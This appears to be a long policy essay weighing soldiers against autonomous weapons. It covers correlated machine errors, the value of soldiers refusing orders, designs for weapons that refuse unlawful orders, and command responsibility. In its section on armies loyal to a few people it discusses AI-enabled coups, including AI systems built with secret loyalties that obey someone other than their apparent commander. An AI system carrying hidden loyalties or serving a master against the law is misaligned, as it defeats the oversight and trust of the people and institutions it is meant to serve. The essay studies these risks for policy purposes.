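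Some of the harm from wrongful attacks grows faster than their number, so a thousand at once can be worse than a thousand spread across many operations. A government can apologise for one mistaken strike across a border, while a thousand in an hour might start a war. An army that makes its mistakes one at a time can also learn from the early ones. Apart from these effects, it isn't obvious that the spread of attacks should matter morally. If each victim counts equally, one wrongful attack in every operation is no better than a thousand in one operation out of every thousand.

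Correlated failures can be nonviolent. In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when boats running the same Anduril software rejected their inputs and idled, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that over a dozen stopped. Crews spent the night towing boats to shore, which was embarrassing but much better than if the boats had opened fire. If designers can make a weapon stop whenever something goes wrong, shared flaws are mainly a military problem. They are more dangerous if the weapon otherwise works normally but misidentifies targets.

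### How correlated the errors are

There seems to be no public measurement of *r* for autonomous weapons. The nearest evidence comes from language models, which do quite different work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It puts the usual range among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

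These figures support Scharre's claim that machines are more alike than people, but not the idea that people are independent. In the formula above, the human range gives a variance of about 100 to 300, and the models' correlation gives about 770. Neither result should be taken as an estimate for weapons or soldiers. Forecasters' errors are correlated partly because a surprising event surprises everyone, and making a forecast is different from deciding to shoot.

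An army could buy from several suppliers so that its weapons don't all share the same flaws. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested a similar precaution on 15 language models, using simple classifiers to predict from each model's internal activity whether claims were true. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

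Two units can fail together by coincidence as well as through a shared flaw. If each has error rate *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, the chance that both fail is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). The classifiers were wrong so often that coincidence accounted for about half of the shared errors, so reducing the correlation achieved little. Coincidence matters much less when failures are rare. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, two independent weapons would both fail once in a million cases. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to about 361 in a million, and one of 0.26 to about 261. Using different suppliers would then prevent more than a quarter of the joint failures, but joint failures would still be far more common than if the weapons failed independently.

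Having several networks vote before a weapon fires may also help less than expected. When language models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. More accurate models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more correlated.

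### Human failures also cluster

In March 1968, soldiers of one American company killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Their decisions were not independent, since the men had the same officers, had been through the same weeks of losses, and believed they had orders to kill. The unlawful killings by Australian special forces in Afghanistan were also concentrated in a few patrols.

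Unit culture can make the number of failures vary as much as a mild software flaw does. Suppose the 1,000 units in the example are soldiers in ten companies of 100, with a correlation of 0.1 between soldiers in the same company and none between companies. The variance in the number of failures is 0.999 × (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 10.9, almost the same as for 1,000 machines with a correlation of 0.01 across the whole force. So Scharre's claim about human diversity is too strong if it means that armies need not worry about clusters of failures.

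His argument still works for the largest disasters. In this example, if one company of 100 soldiers goes wrong, the other nine are unaffected, whereas a flaw in shared software can affect every weapon that uses it. An unlawful order from the top of an army can also reach every company, and governments have used whole armies for massacres. But such an order has to pass through many people who could delay, leak or refuse it, while a bad software update can reach every weapon without anyone noticing the flaw.

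### Knowing what an order is for

Soldiers can often tell when following an order would defeat its purpose. Scharre imagines an armed, fully autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis between two states. The drone attacks something that matches its list of enemy targets and starts a war that its commander was trying to avoid. A lieutenant in the same position would probably know that nobody wanted her to start a war, even if her written orders did not say so.

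Schwarz and Renic, scholars of the ethics of war who belong to ICRAC, treat this lack of understanding as a basic objection. In a 2025 reply to Heller's article on the human in the critique of autonomous weapons, they write that such machines cannot understand human contexts and have no conception of the value of life. They think the laws of war assume a person who can understand these things, even if that person is flawed.

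Heller replies in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the law requires less understanding than this. Most of its central rules distinguish between two categories, such as combatant and civilian or fighting and surrendering, usually based on what people can see. A soldier who privately wants to surrender is not protected until he raises his hands or shows a white flag. Heller thinks the rules are deliberately simple because frightened people have to apply them, and that this "machine logic" makes them suitable for machines.

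This reply works well for raised hands but is weaker for proportionality, because the military advantage of an attack depends on the commander's plan. Heller himself accepts that some cases of distinction need human judgement, including the case of the children with toy guns. The drone in Scharre's crisis may not have broken any rule about targets.

The difference is probably smaller than it was when Scharre wrote in 2016. A large language model can often infer the purpose of an instruction and apply it to a case the instruction does not mention, though the small recognition networks that fit on a cheap drone cannot. But understanding an order's purpose also allows a person to knowingly work against it. The Australian patrol commanders knew what their superiors wanted, which helped them write false reports.

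### Deterrence

A soldier tempted to shoot a prisoner may hold back for fear of prison, but no threat of punishment can influence a drone. Fear of punishment is one of the few controls on soldiers that work when nobody is watching and nobody has foreseen the situation. An officer doesn't need to list every crime a patrol might commit to make its members worry about a court martial.

But punishment deters only people who think they are doing something punishable. The soldiers who fired on the girls in Kunar believed they were attacking insurgents, so a harsher penalty would probably have made no difference, unless it made them slower to fire at anyone. Fear of punishment also gives people who have committed a crime a reason to hide it.

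A machine needs less deterrence than a soldier because it has no desire for revenge. If its makers can protect its logs from tampering, it also has no reason to conceal what it did. An army that replaces a soldier with a machine therefore loses a safeguard against deliberate crimes that the machine would not commit on its own initiative.

### Cheap copies

Armies have to find a willing recruit and then train them for months, but they can copy a weapon's software in seconds. The hardware takes longer, but Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the top performers in a single competition. Nothing suggests that all of these will choose their own targets. If they did, and each had the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrongful attack as in the example above, the expected number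 of wrongful attacks would be 60.

Every government has a limited number of soldiers and has to explain to voters or families why some of them died. This limits where it fights, though people rarely think of it as a form of control. Machines that can be copied cheaply weaken this limit, because an army that can replace its losses from a factory may fight in places where it would not have sent people.

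Copying software spreads improvements as well as flaws. A sergeant who is very good at recognising surrender can teach perhaps a few dozen people in a career, and most of them will be worse at it. Once engineers have a program that recognises surrender well, they can install it on every compatible weapon within a week. Copying makes shared flaws dangerous, but it is also the best reason to think that machines could overtake soldiers.

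### Testing and repair

Heller argues that armies can train machines for more situations than soldiers, because machines do not need to eat, sleep or visit their families. He adds that much of what makes people decide badly in battle is hard to reproduce in an exercise. An instructor can make recruits tired and hot, but cannot make them believe they are about to die. Machines do not feel this fear, so their training does not need to reproduce it.

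Heller could add that testers can run the same program through the same scene a thousand times, changing one detail each time, such as the angle of the sun. Nobody can do this with a soldier, who remembers the last attempt and knows that it is a test. The program used in the field is also identical to the one tested in the laboratory, while a soldier in the second year of a war may be very different from the recruit the army assessed.

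A simulation that leaves out fear may also leave out things that matter to machines, like mud on a lens or an enemy who has studied the software. There is also too much software to check completely. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower rates would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would be harmless.

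Some of these errors appear only after troops use a system in ways its makers did not expect. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The strike killed 28 soldiers, according to *Machine Failing* (2024). The battery had been running for about 100 hours without a restart, and a tiny rounding error in its clock had grown to about a third of a second, so it searched the wrong part of the sky. The army had already found the fault and written a correction, which reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

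That was extremely fast compared with human reform. The international force in Afghanistan took years to learn how to reduce the civilian deaths it caused. Machines are probably easier to correct than soldiers, provided that engineers find a flaw the machines share before it has done most of its damage.

### Reliable for which task, and in whose hands

So far the comparison has assumed that soldiers and machines each have an error rate of their own. The ethicist Wood rejects that assumption in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*. He points out that even a rifle's chance of jamming depends on where it is used and who uses it. It jams less in a temperate forest than in a sandy desert, and less for a marine who keeps clearing out the sand than for someone who has never held a rifle. It is more useful to ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task, place and user.

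Predictability also depends on the user. A dog's owner may easily predict behavior that other people can't. Wood concedes that opaque AI could always do something unexpected, but says the same is true of assault dogs and soldiers, who can still be highly reliable. He also distinguishes between an unreliable weapon and a reliable one that somebody misuses. A missile that homes in on the strongest radio source will hit a civilian transmitter if that is the strongest one around. Anyone who understood the missile would expect this, and the fault lies with the person who fired it there.

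Wood therefore argues that the proper comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using conventional ones, rather than directly between a machine's reliability and a soldier's. A "robotic rifleman" would need at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist, whose skill would affect how well it performed.

A calculation supports his point about settings. Suppose a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both armed and unarmed people, wherever it is used. At a market where 10 of 1,000 people are armed, it will flag 9 or 10 of them and about 50 unarmed shoppers, so roughly five out of six people it flags are unarmed. In a trench where 990 of 1,000 people are armed, it will flag about 940 of them and probably no more than one unarmed person.

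Wood's argument rules out any general claim that machines are either more or less reliable than soldiers. An army can still compare how a particular crew performs with and without the autonomous weapon, on a given task in a given place. Wood also relies a good deal on competent users. An army that buys small drones by the tens of thousands will not have a roboticist for each one, so it should base its estimates on the training its ordinary crews actually get.

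### Whether the comparison is fair

Schwarz and Renic reply that Heller, who accused critics of idealising soldiers, idealises machines himself. Some of his evidence for machine accuracy came from companies with a commercial interest. One company claimed "nearly 95% certainty" in a promotional video for a weapons detector, which it had designed to find concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. Schwarz and Renic want to judge autonomous weapons by what they do now, with the poor data they have, and they call the belief that machines will one day behave better than soldiers "an article of faith".

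Heller agrees that companies' predictions deserve scepticism, and that states must not leave the legal review of a weapon to its manufacturer. But he says his argument never depended on a particular level of performance. His standard is relational. A state may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if it proves that the weapon can comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers could there. He expects machines to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities.

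He then asks what his critics are claiming. If they predict that machines will never do better than soldiers, evidence could prove them wrong. If they reject the comparison altogether, they must oppose autonomous weapons even where these would kill fewer civilians. Schwarz and Renic seem to hold both views at different points. They call a side-by-side comparison unproductive because it treats people as if they were equipment, but they also argue that machines would do worse than soldiers.

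Refusing outright to compare soldiers with machines is the harder view to defend, because it means exposing civilians to greater risk to uphold a principle about who may kill them.

Their doubts about the evidence are stronger. Heller's standard compares average performance, so weapons that share a rare flaw could meet it for years and then all fail at once.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, raises the more practical difficulty that nobody has good statistics on how often soldiers choose the wrong target. Heller points to laboratory studies and to extensive records of how accurately soldiers shoot. But shooting records only show whether soldiers hit what they aimed at, so they would miss errors like the one in Kunar, where the girls were hit by people who aimed at them.

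Bo also doubts that anyone can separate human errors from machine errors. In June 2025 an uncrewed American military boat started up while a crewed boat was towing it out for a test off California. It capsized the towboat and threw the captain into the water. Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled a safety lock, according to an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The accident resulted from both the operator's mistake and a design that let a single mistake start the boat. Engineers then added a physical button to block such commands. Heller accepts that people and machines working together need study, but notes that some states will use the weapons as direct replacements for soldiers.

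### What data would settle the factual part

Heller proposes to assess what soldiers and machines can do now, compare them in specific combat situations, and forecast how each will improve. For the comparison, researchers would need:

- the number of doubtful encounters, including those in which nobody fired, so that they can calculate error rates
- results for crews with and without the autonomous weapon, given the same task, information and time, against opponents who are trying to fool them
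- the software version, sensor, unit and orders involved in each error, to show which failures share a cause
- the total number of attacks before and after an army adopts the weapon
- the time it takes to discover and correct each type of error

Researchers would need about 47,000 independent encounters for each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the encounters came in batches of 1,000 with a correlation of 0.01 within each batch, they would need about 11 times as many. Adding more copies of the same program would not help if the copies all met the same scene, so testers would have to vary the scenes. Simulations could supply that many encounters, but only field records could show whether the simulations were realistic, and armies keep most of those records secret.

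Heller says he will happily join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if machines turn out to be unable to comply with the law better than soldiers do. Schwarz and Renic name no result that would change their minds. Part of their objection concerns what a machine can understand about killing, and an error rate could not change their minds about that part.

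## The soldier's freedom to refuse

An error rate counts the attacks that soldiers or machines should not have made, but not the attacks that soldiers could have made and didn't. A soldier whom nobody fully controls may shoot a prisoner against orders, but may also refuse an order to shoot one. Some critics of autonomous weapons regard this freedom to refuse as a safeguard. If they are right, a weapon that always did what its commander wanted would be worse than a soldier because it was easier to control.

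### What soldiers have refused to do

In December 1943 the German fighter pilot Franz Stigler caught up with a damaged American bomber returning from a raid on Bremen with several wounded crew. The bomber was a lawful target and it was his job to shoot it down, but he chose not to. He flew beside it until it was over the sea, then turned back. He kept quiet about it afterwards because he could have been court-martialled. He and the American pilot, Charles Brown, met in 1990 and confirmed each other's accounts.

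At My Lai in March 1968, the orders were criminal. CBS News reports that leaders told American troops to line up villagers and shoot them. Robert Maples, a machine gunner, later testified that Lieutenant William Calley had told him to fire on villagers in a ditch and that he had refused. The best-known resister that day, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson, had not been ordered to shoot villagers. He landed between the troops and the fleeing villagers and was ready to open fire on the Americans if they fired, according to his medal citation, reproduced by Military Times. WUSF (2006) reports that his crew's efforts led to the order to cease fire. The army gave Thompson and his crew their medals 30 years later.

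In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law against protesters. A military court sentenced him to five years in prison. His troops entered Beijing without him, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

The law allowed Stigler to spare the bomber but didn't require it, whereas it required Maples to refuse Calley's order. Xu's case is harder because the State Council, China's cabinet, had formally declared martial law. A machine that always obeyed the law would have refused Calley's order, but the law would not have required it to spare the bomber, and it might well have followed the order to march into Beijing.

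### Permission without obligation

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, base a case against autonomous weapons on choices like Stigler's. The two law professors accept, for the sake of argument, that such weapons could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. They still object to any weapon that nobody can stop during the attack. Their reasoning runs:

1. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but never require it.
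2. A soldier with a lawful target in his sights can therefore decide not to fire, for any reason or none.
3. A weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person in or on the loop leaves no room for that decision.
4. Armies that replaced soldiers with such weapons could end up using all the force the law allows, all the time, against every lawful target.
5. Something humane would therefore disappear from war even if the weapons never broke the law.

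Their main example comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he also felt that a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature".

Shany and Shereshevsky put less weight on Orwell's sympathy than on his having a choice. They know that an argument from compassion invites the reply that soldiers also act from anger and cruelty, so their argument would also cover a soldier who held his fire on a whim. They connect this choice to human dignity, which they think requires people to feel that their lives are not entirely scripted. The soldier keeps some say in what he does, and the man he is aiming at can hope to be spared.

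They acknowledge that if autonomous weapons reduced suffering dramatically, that could outweigh the loss. Their argument would also be weaker against a weapon that held back as people sometimes do, though they see little sign that states plan to build one. They find more support in the human right to life than in the laws of war. They do not claim that the laws of war already ban these weapons, and would prefer states to write a new rule.

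The weak point is the fourth step. A weapon applies force to the full extent of its instructions, but those can be much narrower than the law. A commander could instruct it to attack only vehicles or to spare retreating soldiers, just as rules of engagement already forbid soldiers from making some lawful attacks. Only unplanned restraint would disappear, and Shany and Shereshevsky point out that even a program for mercy would be scripted in advance.

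The fourth step is more persuasive as a prediction about armies. An army cook asleep in his tent is a lawful target, but few armies have had the spare soldiers, or the wish, to hunt down every cook. Part of what looks like restraint in past wars was probably just scarcity. An army with tens of thousands of cheap drones could kill far more lawful targets, and might do so without considering whether it should.

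The appeal to hope applies to infantry combat and to drones whose operators can see the people below, but it covers fewer cases than Shany and Shereshevsky suggest. People shelled by artillery, or attacked by a pilot above the clouds as in Ekelhof's example, have no more chance of appealing for mercy than people facing a machine. Heller cites the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who asks whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the commander of the plane might in principle relent.

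### Heller on compassion

Heller, who thinks critics compare machines with an idealised soldier, makes three replies to arguments from compassion.

He points out that compassion is irrelevant to obeying the laws of war, because no rule requires soldiers to spare an enemy fighter who has not surrendered, been captured or become too badly hurt to fight. This answers critics who say that the law itself demands compassion, but it doesn't weaken the argument of Shany and Shereshevsky, who start from the same point.

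He also argues that anger and fear do more harm in combat than compassion does good. Compassion cannot prevent mistakes, and he cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Lewis's figure for Afghanistan is lower, at about half. He also cites a list of 20 places where armed groups or governments were each deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. He concludes that soldiers are far more likely to carry out an illegal order than to disobey it.

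That conclusion is plausible, but the list can't establish it. A massacre leaves graves and witnesses, while an officer who quietly ignores an order to commit one may leave no trace. The list also mixes killings that soldiers commit in anger with killings that their leaders want. Machines without anger would help prevent the first kind, but obedient machines would make it easier for leaders who want civilians dead to have them killed.

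His remaining reply is that mercy can have bad results. At Anzio in Italy, during the Second World War, some British soldiers saw a German wandering in the spring sunshine, unaware that he was exposed. They decided to scare him away rather than kill him. Their sergeant was displeased, because the man's friends would now learn where the British trenches were. Charles Brown likewise completed his tour of combat missions after Stigler let him go. Heller adds that if enough soldiers spared the enemy, their side would lose, which would be a disaster if it was defending itself against aggression.

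He also calls the whole argument out of date, since most killing now happens at a distance and a drone operator sees people as little more than "moving smudges". Better cameras have made that description outdated. In May 2023 a Russian soldier alone in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to live. Its operators dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to the Ukrainian lines. The law already required them to spare a man who was clearly surrendering, but the case shows that someone can appeal to an operator several kilometres away.

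The hardest fact for those who value the soldier's freedom is that the men who murdered villagers at My Lai had as much of it as Maples did. In principle, an engineer could build a machine that can spare a lawful target but cannot murder a prisoner, whereas nobody can recruit soldiers with that limit.

### How often soldiers hold back

Heller thinks restraint is too rare to matter, and cites a figure that about 90 per cent of soldiers in the Vietnam War fired at the enemy in combat. This seems to be the only number in this part of the debate. But a soldier who fires in most battles may still let one man go. The other 10 per cent were not necessarily merciful, since soldiers also hold their fire because they are frightened, have no clear shot or want to save ammunition. Marshall's claim that few infantrymen fired in the Second World War would have the same problem even if his data were sound.

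The evidence on the other side is mostly anecdotal. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected Orwell's story and several like it in *Just and Unjust Wars*, largely from memoirs by people who wrote well and thought about what they had done. These soldiers may have been unusual, or they may have described a common experience that others never wrote down. It is hard to tell which, because armies hardly ever record a soldier's decision not to fire.

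A hypothetical campaign shows why it matters that we lack a figure for how often soldiers hold their fire. Suppose soldiers get 10,000 clear shots at lawful targets, hold their fire in 1 per cent of them, and kill 300 civilians by mistake. Machines that made half as many mistakes but never held back would save 150 civilians and kill up to 100 fighters whom soldiers would have spared. If soldiers held back in 5 per cent of cases, the machines would kill up to 500 such fighters. Most people would accept the first trade-off, especially as some of the spared fighters would go on to kill, but the second is harder to judge.

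The evidence about doubtful orders is slightly better. About two in five of the exhausted Norwegian cadets in Heller's evidence were unwilling to shoot at people they could not identify as combatants. That was an exercise, though, and a soldier who refuses a real order can lose his career or his life. But even rare refusals can matter, as when one helicopter crew helped stop a massacre.

### Machines that refuse orders

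If refusal is valuable, engineers could try to build it into weapons. Heller reports that several roboticists think they could program basic rules of war into a weapon so that no ordinary commander could override them. In Arkin's design, changing those rules would require special permission from two key-holders. Such a weapon would not attack anyone it had classified as a civilian, even if an ordinary commander ordered it to.

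Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, propose a more detailed system that they call "robot rules of engagement". An AI system would put every order through these stages:

1. It checks that the order is authentic.
2. It checks that the target is military, that civilian harm would not be excessive, and that the attackers have taken all practicable precautions. It keeps repeating these checks as the situation changes.
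3. It compares the order with treaties, the customs of war and national military manuals, and looks for signs that the person giving it is acting out of revenge or fear.
4. It lets the order go ahead or refuses it.

A system can refuse an order in three increasingly strong ways. In a passive refusal, it alerts the officer to the problem and allows a similar order. In an active refusal, it rejects the order at once but will still assess similar ones. A preventative refusal also blocks similar orders in future. Grimal and Pollard compare these refusals to the device that stops a pilot from stalling an aircraft. They suggest that such a check might have saved the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, which seems right, because the crew had misread accurate data. They would apply the checks even to an order to launch nuclear weapons.

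Countries disagree about when soldiers should refuse orders. American and British soldiers must disobey unlawful orders. German soldiers may also refuse an order that violates human dignity or serves no military purpose. When Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he thought the war illegal, an American military court would not hear that defence, and he later left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. In 2005 a German court acquitted a major who had refused to work on a software project that might have supported the same war.

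Grimal and Pollard leave human dignity out of their own rules, mainly because they think war is inherently undignified, but also because dignity would be hard to turn into code. They expect each state to program its own version. They note that some states may want machines that make sure people follow orders closely, for instance where senior officers do not trust junior ones. The Pentagon's search for a tool with "minimal refusal rates" suggests that states with more relaxed armies may not want much refusal either.

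They also want treaties to outrank national manuals, so that a government could not authorise torture by redefining it, as they say the George W. Bush administration tried to do. This is sensible, but a government willing to rewrite its manual would usually own the software too, and could change that as well.

The main difficulty for a machine judging whether an order is lawful is now establishing the facts rather than reading the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that an OpenAI model earned several A+ grades in law school exams in 2025, while its 2022 predecessor had earned at best a B. But an exam question supplies the facts, and in war a machine gets many of its facts from the people giving it orders. Maples could see that the people in the ditch were villagers. A weapon that receives a list of coordinates labelled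 "enemy positions" may have no way to check the labels, and an officer planning a massacre can write them. Enemies could also exploit refusal by painting red crosses on their ammunition trucks, and a weapon that wrongly refuses to fire can get the soldiers it is protecting killed.

### Armies loyal to a few people

Anyone who wants to take over a country by force needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They planned to storm the Russian parliament, but officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused and several army commanders held back. The coup collapsed within three days. Xu's refusal in 1989 had not stopped the Chinese leadership, which found other commanders who would obey.

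O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, warn that AI could remove this obstacle. They use the term "AI henchmen" for systems that serve their masters whether or not the law allows it. Such a system does not fear prison, and its only reason to obey the law is to keep its master out of trouble. They write mainly about software that does office work, but they think governments might also let it operate military drones and command soldiers. They consider a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" a significant protection against tyranny.

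Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a similar case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They worry that leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, that a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself, and that insiders could build secret loyalties into systems that everyone else trusts. In the last case, a general might believe that he controlled an army of drones until they obeyed someone else.

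Replacing people with copies of one program also changes the chance that a coup fails. Suppose a plotter needs 20 units, the coup fails if at least five refuse, and each human commander has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The coup then fails about 76 per cent of the time. If all 20 units run identical software with a 30 per cent chance of refusing, they all refuse or all obey, and the coup fails only 30 per cent of the time. But if the chance of refusal is only 10 per cent, the human units stop the coup about 4 per cent of the time and the identical machines 10 per cent. Having commanders who decide independently therefore helps only when each is fairly likely to refuse. In reality commanders watch one another, so one commander's refusal or obedience can encourage others to do the same.

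O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require that AI systems in high-stakes government roles refuse illegal orders. If this worked, it could be a more reliable safeguard than human refusal, since every copy would refuse, while some people obey for fear of losing their pensions. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that the proposal treats AI systems as ordinary code, when nobody can reduce the behaviour of systems trained by deep learning to fixed rules. A system that engineers have trained and tested to refuse illegal orders may still obey one in conditions they did not test.

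It is also unclear what following the law would mean. Lawyers disagree about whether to read a statute by its wording or its purpose, and O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop report that designers would have to choose. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that much of the law depends on human states of mind, such as intent, which do not transfer easily to machines. Workshop participants also discussed how people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits.

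Coups pose a deeper difficulty because people who seize power often take over the lawmaking too. A machine that checked the official legal texts in Beijing in 1989 would have found a martial-law decree. Designers could tell it to ignore decrees that conflict with the constitution, but then the machine, or the company that trained it, would be deciding a constitutional question during a crisis. Human officers have to decide such questions too, but citizens can at least hope that hundreds of officers will not all make the same mistake.

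### Control by whom

When a weapon refuses its commander's order, the commander has less control over it. The legislature that passed the law behind the refusal may have more control, or perhaps only the engineers who wrote the refusal rules do. Whether the refusal counts as more human control depends on which humans are supposed to have that control.

Most accounts of meaningful human control do not settle this. A dictator's drone operators could have full information about a crowd of protesters, plenty of time to deliberate and the ability to call off each attack, and could personally approve every shot. They would meet the first two components of the Center for a New American Security's account, except the requirement that their actions be lawful, and the dictator might have changed the law to permit the attacks. Article 36 also asks for accountability, but the operators would be accountable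 to the dictator.

Control by commanders and control by society can therefore require opposite designs. A commander needs a way to override a weapon that malfunctions and wrongly refuses to fire, but a plotter could use the same override on a weapon that rightly refuses. Arkin's two keys would help only if they belonged to people who do not answer to the same boss, such as an army officer and a judge. That might work for changing the basic rules in peacetime, but a platoon under fire could not wait for a judge's approval.

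## How commanders answer for troops and for machines

Courts sometimes try commanders for crimes their troops committed, so they already have to decide how much control over armed people is enough for liability. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish those crimes. Prosecutors must show that the commander had enough control to do either, but not that the control was complete.

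### The legal test

The best-known version is in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). To convict a military commander, prosecutors must prove that:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed crimes
- the commander knew about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances
- the commander did not do everything that was necessary, reasonable and possible to prevent the crimes, repress them or refer them to the authorities
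- the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Judges disagree about how to apply the last requirement, partly because failing to punish a crime cannot have caused that same crime.

Effective control depends more on real power than on rank, so a warlord with no official post may have it and a general whose troops ignore him may not. Signs of effective control include the ability to get orders obeyed, to discipline or replace people, and to withdraw them from the fighting.

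Courts use similar language to decide a different question, when a state answers for an armed group outside its own army. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. It held that the United States would be responsible for the contras' abuses only if it had effective control of the operations in which they committed them. Paying and arming the contras was not enough. In 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control". A state meets this test if it supports an organised group and helps plan or coordinate its military activity, even if it never orders a particular attack. The International Court of Justice kept its stricter test in 2007.

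Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) note in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that command responsibility, unlike the two tests for state responsibility, concerns power over subordinates. A colonel can have effective control over a soldier without taking any part in the operation where the soldier committed a crime. The tests for states matter little for a state's own soldiers or drones, because a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces anyway.

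### The Bemba case

Jean-Pierre Bemba led the Mouvement de libération du Congo (MLC), a Congolese rebel movement with its own army. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to support its president. Over the next four and a half months, MLC soldiers murdered, raped and looted. The ICC convicted Bemba as their commander in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

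He set up an inquiry, spoke to his troops and wrote to a UN representative about the allegations. But the inquiry led to the trial of only seven soldiers, for looting minor items and small sums of money, and did not pursue reports of rape, according to the full appeal judgment of the ICC (2018). The trial judges thought he mainly wanted to protect the movement's image. They said he could have trained and supervised his troops properly, dismissed offenders, moved units away from civilians or withdrawn the force.

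On 8 June 2018 the appeal judges overturned Jean-Pierre Bemba's conviction by three votes to two. The ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018) lists seven errors in how the trial judges had assessed the measures he took in response to his troops' crimes. The trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties a "remote commander" faces in investigating crimes in a foreign country. They had blamed him for inquiries that other people carried out badly, and had treated his wish to protect his troops' reputation as evidence that his measures were inadequate. They had also judged the measures against a whole wave of crimes, although the appeal judges counted only one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillage as properly before the court. The two dissenting judges thought the trial court had properly considered his limitations, and noted that he could not point to any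 investigation he had attempted and found impossible.

The majority ruled on how much a commander with effective control must do with it, but did not decide whether Bemba had such control. A critic in the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* wrote that the ruling set the bar "quite low".

An officer who launches an autonomous weapon could make a similar defence, citing distance, jamming and software that nobody can read. But unlike Bemba, who did not choose how far away the Central African Republic was, the officer may have chosen a weapon that nobody can recall. The ruling gives little guidance on whether commanders can use limits they imposed on themselves as a defence.

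### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias propose treating an autonomous weapon itself as a subordinate. They write about cyber weapons such as Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant and could not communicate with its operators once inside. Most of their reasoning would also apply to drones. A commander can give a weapon instructions, restrict where it operates, monitor it and withdraw it, and these powers resemble most of the signs of effective control over soldiers. If the weapon is too fast to supervise or out of contact, a court would have to decide whether control was still effective. If it began to pursue a goal outside its commander's instructions, the commander would no longer have effective control and so would not bear command responsibility.

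Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, answers that armies withdraw, replace and restrict all their weapons, and nobody concludes from this that a missile is a subordinate. Humanitarian law imposes duties on people, and a weapon cannot have a duty or receive delegated responsibility. She thinks people can control an autonomous weapon, but only as they control a tool. Heller says nearly all scholars agree with her that a machine cannot be a subordinate for this purpose.

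Article 28 also requires a crime, which normally has a mental part, such as intent, and a physical part, such as an attack on civilians. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that software could meet the mental requirement if it registers what is in front of it and predicts what its attack will do. But they prefer to say that the physical part is enough. They argue that a commander can still be liable for failing to stop a soldier who kills villagers but is too mentally ill to be guilty. Spadaro thinks the comparison fails because such a soldier is an exception among people who can normally be guilty of crimes, while no machine can be.

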